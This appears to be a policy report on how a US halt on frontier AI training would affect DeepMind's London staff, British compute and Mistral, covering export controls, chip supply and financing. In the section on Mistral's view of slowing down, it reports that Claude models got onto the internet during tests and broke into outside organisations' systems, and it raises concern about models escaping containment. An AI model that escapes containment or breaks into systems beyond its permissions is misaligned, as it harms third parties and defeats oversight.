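An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The cluster that trained A.X K1 would exceed it.

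Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the chips between sites, because BIS adds together the chips in data centres that share work over a network. The rule also applies after the sale. If a data centre in Norway bought its chips for European customers and later rented a thousand of them to a Chinese laboratory, it would need a licence for the change of use. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

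None of this restricts Mistral or Cohere, and it may help them a little, because Chinese tenants will have to give up some chips that others could then rent. But the rule shows that Washington can attach conditions to chips in foreign data centres based on what their users do. With a few wording changes, the same provision could require a licence for any data centre that supports frontier training, whatever the developer's nationality. That would cut supply only to frontier developers and let Nvidia keep selling to banks and hospitals.

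### What an installed chip still needs

Chips that a developer already owns would keep working immediately after a cut-off. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switch. The installed drivers and libraries would also keep working, and much of the software that runs on top of them is open source, including the widely used training framework PyTorch.

The developer would lose updates, technical support and spare parts. The November rule covers software and technology as well as hardware, so a similar ban would cut off driver updates as well as chips. Losing updates and support would be a minor problem at first, but a more serious one when a new AI model design runs into a fault that only Nvidia's engineers can fix. Parts would be a bigger problem for the newest machines. A large Grace Blackwell rack connects 72 chips through Nvidia's own switches, and an operator with no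 supplier would have to take parts from some racks to repair others.

Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model in 2024 gives some idea of how fast a cluster would shrink without replacement chips. Over 54 days, faults in the processors and their memory interrupted the run roughly 200 times on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. If every fault had destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost about 8% of its chips a year. That figure is pessimistic for H100s because many faults need only a restart, though newer chips could do worse. At that rate, Mistral's 13,800 chips near Paris would fall to about 10,700 after three years, which is still almost three times as many as the company used to train Large 4. American cloud companies write off their servers over five or six years, partly because newer chips do the same work with less electricity. A developer that can't buy newer chips would have good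 reason to keep its old ones longer.

The US government has not tried to take away installed chips, even from Chinese owners. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that genuine data-centre operators who otherwise follow the rules may continue their existing operations.

Moving chips would be harder, because American export law covers transfers within a foreign country as well as shipments across borders. Under a strict cut-off, a French developer buying used chips from a French cloud company could need permission from the US government. The two companies might not ask for it. They obey the law today largely to keep their access to American technology, and a complete cut-off would remove much of that reason, although the US government could still threaten financial sanctions.

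### The levers of the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea

The United States also depends on other countries for chips. TSMC makes the processors that Nvidia designs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside each processor, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest.

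These restrictions would take effect at very different speeds. If South Korea stopped exporting memory, Nvidia's production would fall sharply within months, once existing stocks ran out. If TSMC stopped shipping chips from Taiwan, the effect would be worse, because its Arizona factory could replace only a small part of the lost output. If ASML refused to sell new machines, this would mostly slow the construction of new factories, since existing machines would keep running for years, although they need ASML's parts and maintenance.

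An embargo against the United States would first hit the embargoing country's own most valuable companies, because Nvidia is one of TSMC's largest customers and the main buyer of advanced memory. Washington could also retaliate. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego, and Taiwan depends on American weapons. Samsung and SK Hynix run large factories in China on US licences for chipmaking tools, which now come up for renewal every year, according to Introl.

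These countries can stop Nvidia from getting chips, but they can't easily give Nvidia's chips to anyone else, because Nvidia owns the designs and the software, and TSMC makes the processors to Nvidia's order. A threat to cut off supplies would help a developer only if it led to a deal, such as South Korea keeping memory exports open in return for continued sales of finished chips to Korean laboratories. South Korea has a good chance of getting such a deal, because American companies would still need memory to serve their customers during a halt on training. Canada and India have nothing comparable to offer in chipmaking. France could ask the Netherlands for help, but the Dutch government would have to accept a trade war with Washington to help Mistral.

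### Chips from other suppliers

Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, makes the best-known alternative, the Ascend series. According to Huawei's September 2025 specifications, its Ascend 950 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. That is about half as fast as an H100 and a fifth as fast as one of the chips used to train Mistral Large 4. A developer can make up for slower chips by using more of them, as Huawei does in its own large systems, but this takes more electricity. Developers who switch to Ascend also have to rewrite software they built for Nvidia chips.

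Supply is the larger obstacle. If China has received about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022, its total is around 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about as much as OpenAI used at the end of 2025. That total includes American chips, so Huawei's share is smaller. Chinese laboratories have been renting Nvidia chips abroad because they can't get enough at home, and the November rule will make them want Huawei's output even more. China might still sell a few tens of thousands of chips to a friendly government for political reasons. That would be enough for one training run of 10²⁶ operations, but far too few for a leading laboratory's research programme.

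Buying from Huawei also carries a legal risk. In May 2025, BIS warned companies that using Ascend chips, even outside the United States, could violate American export law because Huawei had probably used American technology without a licence to develop or produce them.

Other countries' designs are further from replacing Nvidia for training. The consortium behind A.X K1 includes Rebellions, a Korean AI chip designer, yet it trained the model on Nvidia chips. Rebellions' chips are made for inference, but they could still help during a cut-off by taking over the work of serving customers, which would free Nvidia chips for training.

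## Google DeepMind in London and Britain's own capacity

Britain has one of the strongest AI research staffs in the world, but Google, an American company, employs the researchers and owns the computers they use to train models. If Google had to stop frontier training, a thousand or more people who know the work would still live in London, but most of what they would need to continue it is elsewhere.

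### How Google came to own DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence, when few investors took the idea seriously. The American investor Peter Thiel got nearly half the company for $2.3 million, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese retelling of its history. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for about $650 million. Hassabis was tired of repeatedly raising money, and Google offered computing power and promised to let the laboratory run itself.

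The founders spent years trying to give that promise legal force. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had asked for a structure like a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google had ended the talks a few weeks earlier. A separate board in London might have had some say over the research during a US halt. Instead, Alphabet owns the British company's only share through another British company, according to DeepMind Technologies' *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024. Hassabis was not on DeepMind Technologies' board that year. Its two directors were Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, whom Companies House lists as living in Ireland.

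In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its laboratory in California, to form Google DeepMind. The researchers stayed on separate continents, which slowed decisions and frustrated people in both places, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). In August 2026 Google gave day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Hassabis became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and remains in London.

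Three DeepMind engineers told Fortune that this moved power from London to California (Nolan, 2026, *Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO*). A Google spokesperson denied it and said that much of the leadership would stay in London. Both accounts could be accurate, since leaders can live in London while someone in California oversees the main product. According to Constantin's *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (2026), oversight of Gemini, Google's family of large models, moved with Kavukcuoglu, its only co-lead still at Google. The head of an important AI coding project has also moved to California. The London staff would be less able to run a Gemini-sized project on their own today than two years ago.

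### Staff and money

Google DeepMind had about 6,000 employees worldwide in 2025, according to its Wikipedia article. Google doesn't publish a figure for London. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, puts the British staff at roughly 1,000 to 2,000, which would be between a sixth and a third of the total.

The company's accounts give a rough check on that estimate. DeepMind Technologies reported staff and related costs of £1,012 million for 2024, or between £500,000 and £1 million a head, which is high but believable for this industry. OpenAI's British arm spent £2.3 million per employee in 2025, mostly on salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*).

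All of DeepMind Technologies' £1,325 million turnover in 2024 came from other Alphabet companies, which pay it to do research under contract. Google LLC, Alphabet's main American operating company, also promises in writing to support it financially for at least twelve months at a time. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) credits Google's cash flow with letting the researchers do long-range work without worrying much about revenue. Without Alphabet, the London laboratory would need more than £1 billion a year for its staff, plus the cost of computing.

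The computing hardly appears in the British accounts. The company spent about £102 million on everything except staff in 2024, down from £564 million in 2023. The directors attribute the drop in total expenses to lower charges from other Alphabet companies. Even if all £102 million had gone on compute, it would have paid for only around 16,000 H100-equivalents for the year, at about a dollar per H100-hour. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind as a whole at the end of 2024 is 420,000 H100-equivalents.

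### Where Google trains Gemini

Google trains Gemini on its own chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Its 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes a training run on several groups of 8,960 TPUs, spread over more than one data centre and working in step. Google did not name the sites. Chips that work in step across sites need very fast connections, so the buildings were probably close together. Google's large clusters in the American Midwest would fit that description better than anything it has in Europe.

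The British company doesn't run such a cluster. It used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy in 2024, including heating, or about 845 kilowatts on average. That would power roughly a thousand H100-equivalents if the offices used none of it. The computer equipment on its balance sheet cost £709,000 and is fully depreciated. It paid its suppliers only about £15 million in the first half of 2026, according to its official payment filing, *Published reports* (2026).

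Google opened a data centre at Waltham Cross, north of London, in September 2025. Google said it would support services such as Search, Maps and its cloud business. It may contain TPUs, but Google hasn't published a number.

### What London could do alone

If an American law ordered Alphabet to stop and the London researchers wanted to carry on without it, they would first need the models. The British company's accounts don't show who owns Gemini's weights and code. The balance sheet lists almost no intellectual property, but it would list almost none in any case, because the company writes off all its research costs as they arise. Under contracts for research services, the customer usually owns the results, and here the customer is another part of Alphabet. Ownership may not matter much, because Alphabet can replace the British company's directors at any time.

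Patents would be the smallest obstacle. DeepMind Technologies has filed many in its own name, but AI laboratories routinely publish and reuse one another's methods and have rarely sued over them. A copy of the model weights would be far more useful than the patents, but engineers who took one without permission would risk prosecution for computer misuse and a lawsuit over trade secrets. They would also have to adapt software built for TPUs to whatever other chips they could find. They could legally start again from an open-weight model, but that would take longer.

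The researchers could leave more easily, though not at once. They are employed by Alphabet companies other than DeepMind Technologies, probably including Google UK, which provides research services to the group. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of DeepMind's British contracts barred staff from joining a competitor for up to a year. English courts enforce such clauses if they go no further than the employer's legitimate interests require, whereas California refuses to enforce nearly all of them. A judge might be less willing to enforce a year's ban if Google had stopped competing, but Google's trade secrets would still deserve protection. American citizens in London would face a further problem if Congress applied the halt to them personally.

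Many people have still left. John Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who worked on the protein-structure system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, and others have founded companies. So the London staff could disperse to new employers after a halt without any dramatic break from Google. It is less clear how many would want to resume the same work. FutureSearch reports that roughly 300 of them have joined a campaign to unionize over Google's military contracts. Staff who object to how Google uses AI might welcome a halt.

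### What British law allows

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers review and block acquisitions that threaten national security, but only those made since November 2020, so it doesn't cover the sale of DeepMind in 2014. The Act also covers the transfer of assets such as source code and trade secrets. In 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester licensing camera technology to a Chinese company. They might be able to stop Alphabet moving code out of its British subsidiary, but this would achieve little if Alphabet already had a copy in California. The Act gives them no power over an owner that tells its staff to stop work.

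The older Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 goes further. It lets a minister forbid businesses in Britain to comply with foreign trade controls that apply outside the foreign country's territory and damage British trade. Britain used it in 1982, when the United States tried to stop American subsidiaries and licensees abroad from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The government ordered several companies in Britain, some of them American-owned, to ignore the ban and honour their contracts. The United States lifted the ban that November.

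A ban on training AI is harder to describe as a control on international trade than a ban on selling pipeline equipment. Ministers could make that argument more easily against an export cut-off. Even a valid order would bind only the business in Britain. The pipeline companies had their factories in the country, but Google could disconnect London from the TPUs without anyone in Britain having to act.

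Parliament could also quickly pass a law giving ministers control of DeepMind. In April 2025 it passed such a law in a single Saturday for British Steel's works at Scunthorpe, whose Chinese owner was preparing to close the blast furnaces. With DeepMind, the government would gain a company with offices, contracts and very little computing equipment, and the staff could resign the next day.

A negotiated sale would avoid most of these problems, because the buyer could acquire code, weights and employment contracts together. Alphabet would have to agree, and so would the US government if the halt restricted transfers. The buyer would then have to pay the £1 billion staff bill and the cost of finding another source of compute.

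### The other American laboratories in London

OpenAI and Anthropic have smaller research offices in London. OpenAI's British arm employed an average of 110 people in 2025, at a total cost of £258 million. Anthropic is preparing space for 800 people, according to FutureSearch. Google announced in November that it plans to buy another building in London (Alessi, 2026, *We're expanding our London home in King's Cross*).

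These offices increase the number of people a British developer could hire, but for now they also compete with it for staff. American owners control all three. A halt on US soil would make the London offices more valuable to these owners, because staff in London could keep working.

### Britain's own machines

Chatham House describes three tiers of computing in British policy: machines that the state owns or allocates, private machines in Britain, and access to machines abroad through foreign partners. It considers a fully home-grown capability unrealistic for economic and practical reasons, and the size of the public machines supports that judgement.

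The largest is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100. In 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, the whole machine would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days:

5,448 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is a little less than the central estimate for Mistral Large 4. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take almost 18 months, during which the universities and start-ups that share the machine could not use it. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of TPUs, each with about three quarters of Isambard-AI's computing power.

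Cambridge has a smaller machine, Dawn, with about a thousand Intel accelerators, and the government announced in January 2026 that it would expand the site with AMD chips. In 2025, ministers promised to increase public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. Twenty times Isambard-AI's capacity would be about 109,000 H100-equivalents, enough to train a model at today's frontier. By 2030, though, the frontier will have moved unless a halt or something else stops it.

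The private projects are larger, but their main customers are American. Nscale, a London company that builds AI data centres, has a contract to install about 23,000 Nvidia GB300 chips for Microsoft at Loughton in Essex, with delivery planned for early 2027. Their combined computing power would equal that of about 58,000 H100s, over ten times that of Isambard-AI. OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced another project, Stargate UK, in September 2025, with up to 8,000 chips at first and perhaps 31,000 later. OpenAI paused it in April 2026, citing energy prices and regulation.

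If a US halt left Microsoft with chips it couldn't use for training, Nscale might find a British developer to take them if the lease allowed it, though Microsoft might well prefer to keep them for inference. Ministers can't reserve computing time at Loughton for a developer they favour, as they can on Isambard-AI.

The government has set aside up to £500 million for its Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies and helps them get computing time. The full £500 million would cover DeepMind's staff costs for about six months, or rent about 19,000 GB300 chips for a year at the 2025 price. That is a little over half of the computing that the cheapest plausible attempt to match today's frontier would need. The Unit spreads its money over many companies, so each will get far less than the full amount.

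### Start-ups by former DeepMind researchers

The best-funded independent candidate is Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver founded in London after leaving DeepMind. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, Europe's largest first funding round, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Two American venture firms, Sequoia and Lightspeed, led the round. At the same rental price, $1.1 billion would rent about 32,000 GB300 chips for a year, which is close to the lower estimate for matching the frontier, but Ineffable could rent fewer because it must also pay salaries.

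Ineffable's stated aim is superintelligence. Silver wants to rely on reinforcement learning from the start, instead of first training a model on human writing. In September the company hired six senior people with the title of cofounder. Four came from DeepMind, and three of those had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, which beat top players at the video game StarCraft II.

Games suit this method because a computer can play millions of them and each has a clear result. Business decisions and scientific theories often can't be scored this way, and real-world experience takes longer to gather. Nobody has yet shown that trial and error leads to general ability without an underlying language model. If it does, estimates based on parameters and tokens will be a poor guide to how much compute Ineffable needs. Its prospects are therefore harder to judge than those of Mistral, which uses a known method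 on a smaller scale.

Other offshoots of DeepMind work on narrower problems. Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet company that Hassabis also runs, uses AI to design drugs. It is seeking a valuation of up to $50 billion, according to Koopman (2026) in *Google DeepMind’s London AI drug spinout eyes $50bn valuation*. It could raise enough money for a frontier model, but that is not its purpose, and it has the same American parent as DeepMind.

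### What the government wants

Prime Minister Andy Burnham has shown more interest in controlling frontier AI than in building it. In September, he first presented Britain's 2027 G20 presidency as a route to a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November, he told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human direction, and called on countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

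The proposed Manchester Compact has four parts, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And the public should have reason to be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

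Burnham acted partly on advice from the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models. The Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham is setting up a Cabinet committee on AI and will chair it. The latest Budget added £500 million for testing frontier models, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. This money is separate from the Sovereign AI Unit's, and none of it is for training a British model.

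The Compact does not ban training or limit compute, so a British developer could accept all of it and still pursue superintelligence. But a prime minister who has called self-improving AI a dangerous tipping point would find it awkward to use the 1980 Act, or a new law, to help a London laboratory defy an American halt. Britain would more likely use the halt to seek the agreement it already wants. Until that agreement was in place, Burnham's proposal would not stop Ineffable from continuing.

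## Mistral and the other laboratories of continental Europe

Mistral, in Paris, is the strongest independent developer outside the United States and China. It owns its models, trains them on its own chips, and has no parent company that could order it to stop, as Alphabet could order Google DeepMind in London. But Mistral buys those chips from Nvidia, and American companies provide part of its capital and much of its expected income.

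### From Mixtral to Large 4

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023, according to The Next Web's *Mistral secures $830M from seven banks* (2026). Mensch came from Google DeepMind, and the other two from Meta. By March 2026 Mistral had around 860 employees. Lample, the chief scientist, leads about 300 researchers, according to Franzen.

Mistral made its name with small open-weight models, including Mixtral, an early mixture-of-experts model from December 2023. Its large models have grown quickly since then:

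| Model | Released | Parameters | Active per token | Training chips | Licence for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large 2 | July 2024 | 123 billion | all | not disclosed | research only |
| Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 3,000 H200 | Apache 2.0, almost unrestricted |
| Large 4 | October 2026 | about 1.05 trillion | 49 billion | 3,800 Grace Blackwell | Mistral's own, with one main restriction |

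Willison noted at the time, in *Mistral Large 2*, that Mistral had sized the model to run on a single server. Companies had to pay to use it commercially. With Large 3, Mistral returned to the mixture-of-experts design. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so the cluster behind Large 4 had roughly three times the computing power of the one behind Large 3.

The company also used to keep separate models for reasoning, images and programming. In March 2026, it combined all three in a smaller model, Small 4 (Mistral, 2026). Large 4 combines them as well. It reads text and images, accepts up to a million tokens at once, and lets the user choose how long it reasons before answering. It processes each token with 4 experts picked for that token and one expert shared by all tokens.

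*Mistral launches open-source Mistral Large 4, details AI roadmap* (Deutscher, 2026) describes how Mristral ran the reinforcement learning. Its software gives the model tens of thousands of tasks at once, each with tools such as a search engine or a place to run code, and with tests that check the result. The model attempts new tasks while training continues on finished ones, so a slow task doesn't hold up the rest. The model generated 33 billion tokens a day, and Mistral trained on just under half of them.

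These numbers allow an estimate of the computation used in the last stage. At that rate, the model would have written about 700 billion tokens in the three weeks between the preview and the release of the weights, and trained on about 340 billion. At two operations per active parameter for each token written and six for each token trained on, the total is about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of the estimate for the main training run, though long contexts would add to this. Over the same three weeks, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, rose from 28% to 41%.

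A stage like this takes few operations, so it would barely count under a law that defines frontier training by the number of operations, and anyone with Large 4's weights and a moderate number of chips could continue training where Mistral stopped.

### A release in stages

During the October preview, Large 4 ran only on Mistral's own servers. According to *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company gave selected developers, cybersecurity firms and government agencies a version with fewer restrictions and more features for security work. These testers had three weeks to look for dangerous behaviour. Mistral published the weights on 29 October, two days later than planned.

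The preview was Mistral's last chance to correct the model before anyone could copy it. In Mistral's tests, the released version refused 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking. But as Maier points out, anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, and Mistral had already seen some misuse for hacking during the preview. Mistral did not include the less restricted version in the public release.

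Anyone may download, modify and use the model commercially, but a company that wants to sell access to it needs a separate licence. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral also published a compressed version that runs on four Nvidia B200 or B300 chips. Many universities and medium-sized companies could afford that hardware.

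According to Maier, Large 4 is the best open-weight model from outside China but trails the leading Chinese ones. Lample told VentureBeat that larger models would follow.

### Chips and sites

Mistral's main cluster is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. The site belongs to Eclairion, a French operator that can supply up to 60 megawatts, according to Data Center Dynamics, although Mistral calls its data centres its own.

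In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million to put 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips there, which would bring the site to 44 megawatts. Laurent notes in *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU* (2026) that Mistral did not say how much of the 44 megawatts these chips would take. Training Large 4 used about 10 megawatts for 3,800 chips, so at the same rate 13,800 would need roughly 36.

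Part of the site is certainly running, but it is unclear whether all of it is. The new cluster was due to start operating by the end of June. w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* says a 40-megawatt training site already exists at Bruyères. However, NVIDIA wrote in 2026 that Mistral was still building the 44-megawatt centre and that a first deployment of 18,000 GB200 systems was operational.

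The chip counts from Nvidia and the banks can't be added together. If each chip drew as much power as in the Large 4 run, 18,000 chips would need about 47 megawatts, and adding the GB300s would take the total far above Eclairion's 60 megawatts. Nvidia may have repeated a planned figure, or the two counts may overlap. None of these accounts confirms that all 13,800 GB300s are running. The 3,800 chips that trained Large 4 are the only ones Mistral has shown it used for a large model.

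Mistral announced in February 2026 that it would invest €1.2 billion in Sweden, at a data centre in Borlänge due to open in 2027. According to w.media, the site will house Nvidia's next generation of chips for both training and inference. Mistral's programme in France and Sweden totals €4 billion, and the company aims to reach 200 megawatts of capacity by the end of 2027 and a gigawatt by 2030.

With as many chips per megawatt as Bruyères, 200 megawatts would power about 63,000 GB300 chips, or 160,000 H100-equivalents. Newer chips would do more with the same electricity. This much computing power is within the range estimated above for matching today's frontier, if Mistral reserved most of the chips for its own research. It doesn't plan to, because it is selling much of the capacity to others.

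The gigawatt is much less certain. The Bruyères loan works out at about $60,000 per chip, including installation and some running costs. Equipping a gigawatt at that price would cost around $19 billion. *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral had built almost none of that capacity in August 2026.

Mistral is also a partner in Campus IA, a still larger project at Fouju, southeast of Paris, with Nvidia, the French public investment bank Bpifrance and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund. The grid operator RTE (2026) has agreed to supply 240 megawatts by the end of 2027 and 700 megawatts before the end of 2029. The partners want to begin operations in 2028 and eventually reach 1.4 gigawatts. With the same computing power per megawatt as Bruyères, the finished campus would have about as much computing power as Anthropic used at the end of 2025.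 Mistral would have to share it with other users, and by then today's leaders will have far more unless something stops their expansion.

### Who pays for it

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion in a funding round led by Samsung Electronics. The round valued the company at more than €21 billion, nearly double its previous valuation, according to Euronews' *Mistral AI raises record €3 billion in Samsung-led funding round* (2026). ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, had led a round of €1.7 billion a year earlier.

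If Mistral spent the whole €3 billion (about $3.4 billion) on renting chips, it could almost pay for the most expensive attempt to match the frontier estimated above, but it could not spend that much every year. Its annualized revenue was just over $400 million in February 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier. The company hoped to reach $1 billion by December, which is about a tenth of what a leading American laboratory spends on research compute in a year.

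Linklaters, the law firm that advised the lenders, describes the bank loan as limited-recourse financing, the first in Europe for AI chips. In such a loan, the banks rely mainly on the equipment's earnings for repayment and have little claim on the rest of the company. At the 2025 rental price, a GB300 rented out all year earns about $35,000 before electricity and other costs. A loan of $60,000 per chip therefore looks reasonable, but only if the chips have paying users. Mistral plans to use the cluster for customers' training and inference as well as its own models.

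Mistral is raising money for later sites by selling computing time in advance. Customers commit for about five years, with no early exit, and get "European Compute Units" to spend once the data centres open. The first five buyers are ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. Stanciuc points out that ASML's order gives lenders weaker evidence of demand than an outsider's would, because ASML is also an investor in Mistral.

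Microsoft may become Mistral's largest customer. According to La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026), Microsoft agreed in July to use part of Mistral's European computing capacity in a deal worth several billion dollars. The contract should help Mistral borrow, but Mistral can't train on the chips Microsoft is using.

### The American part

The chips are the most important American contribution and the hardest to replace. Nvidia supplies all the training chips Mistral has disclosed for its last two large models, as well as those for Bruyères. It is also a Mistral shareholder and a partner in Campus IA. If the supply were cut off, Mistral would still have the chips already installed, but nearly everything it plans for 2027 and later would stop.

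Mistral could more easily do without American investors. Its *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists many in the September round, including BlackRock funds, Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, Lightspeed and Salesforce Ventures. PSG Equity, from Boston, was one of the three lead investors. But companies from South Korea and the Netherlands led the last two rounds, and none of the seven banks behind the loan is American. Mistral could still raise money if the US government banned new American investment, though probably less and on worse terms.

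Samsung and ASML are also important to the chip supply chain, but the South Korean and Dutch governments would decide whether to impose an embargo on Mistral's behalf. Both companies also have far more to lose in the United States than they have invested in Mistral.

Mistral depended more heavily on American cloud companies before it built its own clusters. Until 2026, it ran its models and gave customers access to chips through Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave. It now trains and serves Large 4 on its own machines in Europe. It has also bought Koyeb, a Paris start-up that makes cloud software.

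What happened to Microsoft's share of the chips would depend on the form of the halt. Under a halt on US companies, Microsoft could keep its share for inference. If Microsoft no longer needed the chips, Mistral might get them back for research but lose the income meant to pay for them.

The French state might step in if an American law caused Mistral to run out of money, though state support can't produce Nvidia chips. Bpifrance has bought shares in Mistral, lent it money and joined Campus IA, and Caisse des Dépôts has ordered computing time. A government this closely involved would find it hard to let the company fail.

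### Mistral's view of slowing down

In an interview with CNBC on 29 September 2026, Mensch called the American debate over AI safety "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). OpenAI had cancelled a model the day before because it failed the company's own safety standards. A few weeks before the interview, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged laboratories to improve their models more slowly. CNBC reported that Mistral had no plans to slow down.

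Mensch thinks the danger comes from AI agents with many tools, because these agents can do things nobody expected. He thinks companies need systems to contain them, and Mistral sells its customers monitoring for this purpose.

Recent accidents give this some support. In July, Anthropic described three cases in which Claude models got onto the internet during tests and broke into other organisations' real systems. Better containment might have prevented all three. But the models themselves carried out the break-ins, and people who want a slower pace worry that future models will be better at escaping containment. Mensch's remedy also suits a hosted model better than an open-weight one. Mistral can monitor agents that run on its own servers or at its customers' sites, but someone who downloads Large 4 decides which tools it can use and whether anyone monitors it.

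Mensch also has commercial reasons for his view, since a company that is behind gains most from continuing while the leaders pause. He told CNBC that the American lead was "not extremely large" and that Mistral's next model would narrow it "very significantly". But the gap may be larger than he suggests, because Large 4 falls well behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on common programming tests, according to Deutscher.

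Mensch's answer does not show that Mistral would ignore every halt, because he was responding to a proposal for voluntary restraint from his competitors. A French or European law would bind Mistral whatever he thought of it. Mistral would not be bound by an American law, and nothing he has said suggests that it would follow one out of solidarity.

### Should Europe build frontier models at all?

Some European leaders want to leave the most advanced models to the United States and China. Mensch attacked this idea in his essay "Build or surrender" on 15 October (Constantin, 2026, *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*). He argued that Europe had made the same mistake with the internet and now pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. The owner of a closed model also sets its price, decides what customers may do with it and chooses which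 versions remain available. Five days later, he warned that Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building.

Jarek Kutylowski, chief executive of the German translation company DeepL, made a similar argument, using programmers as an example. Software companies now spend on AI models some of the money they used to spend on engineers' salaries. When the models are American, that money leaves Europe.

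Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and the head of Legora, a Swedish company that makes AI software for lawyers, disagree. They think Europe has more to gain from using frontier AI than from building it. European companies and institutions that buy access to a frontier model don't have to pay for a training cluster, and Claude Fable 5.2 is better than any model Mistral can sell them today.

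Cost is this side's best argument. The money that a leading American laboratory spends on research compute in a year could help many European hospitals, factories and public offices use existing models. Companies that bought a weak European model out of loyalty would become less productive.

Mensch's figure of €260 billion doesn't refute this. It is the cost of depending on American technology for cloud computing and software of every kind, and it doesn't show how much of that a European model would save. Training in Europe also sends money to America, since most of a cluster's cost is Nvidia chips. Kutylowski's argument is stronger because the sums he describes will grow as AI does more of the work. The builders' other strong argument is about control. The June order against Anthropic's newest models is an example of the risk Mensch described when he wrote about who sets the terms.

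Europe could get some protection against such a cut-off without training its own models. Its companies could keep copies of the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, and run them on their own machines. But those copies would become outdated, and Europe might not get newer ones if Chinese developers stopped publishing their models.

A US halt would change this dispute. If Europe had chosen to rely on American models, it would fall behind China unless it joined the halt and persuaded China to join too. Supporters of a European frontier laboratory could argue that the halt was the best chance they would ever have to catch up. Those who never wanted such a laboratory would give up less by joining the halt.

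For now, European institutions are doing some of both. The Scaleup Europe Fund, which the Commission helped set up and the Swedish investment firm EQT manages, co-led Mistral's September funding round. Mensch promises to increase Mistral's computing capacity sixfold within a year. If Mistral starts from the 35,000 H100-equivalents planned for Bruyères, it would then have about 210,000, almost exactly what Anthropic had at the end of 2024.

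### The other laboratories

No other developer in continental Europe is close to Mistral in general-purpose models. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, Germany, was once its main rival. It announced more than $500 million in funding in 2023, although much of that was research money and orders rather than equity investment. In September 2024 its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that a European language model was not enough of a business by itself. Aleph Alpha turned to software that helps companies and governments use AI models, including those of other developers. Its experience supports doubts that Europe can afford to develop frontier models, since even half a billion dollars would not have kept it competitive for long.

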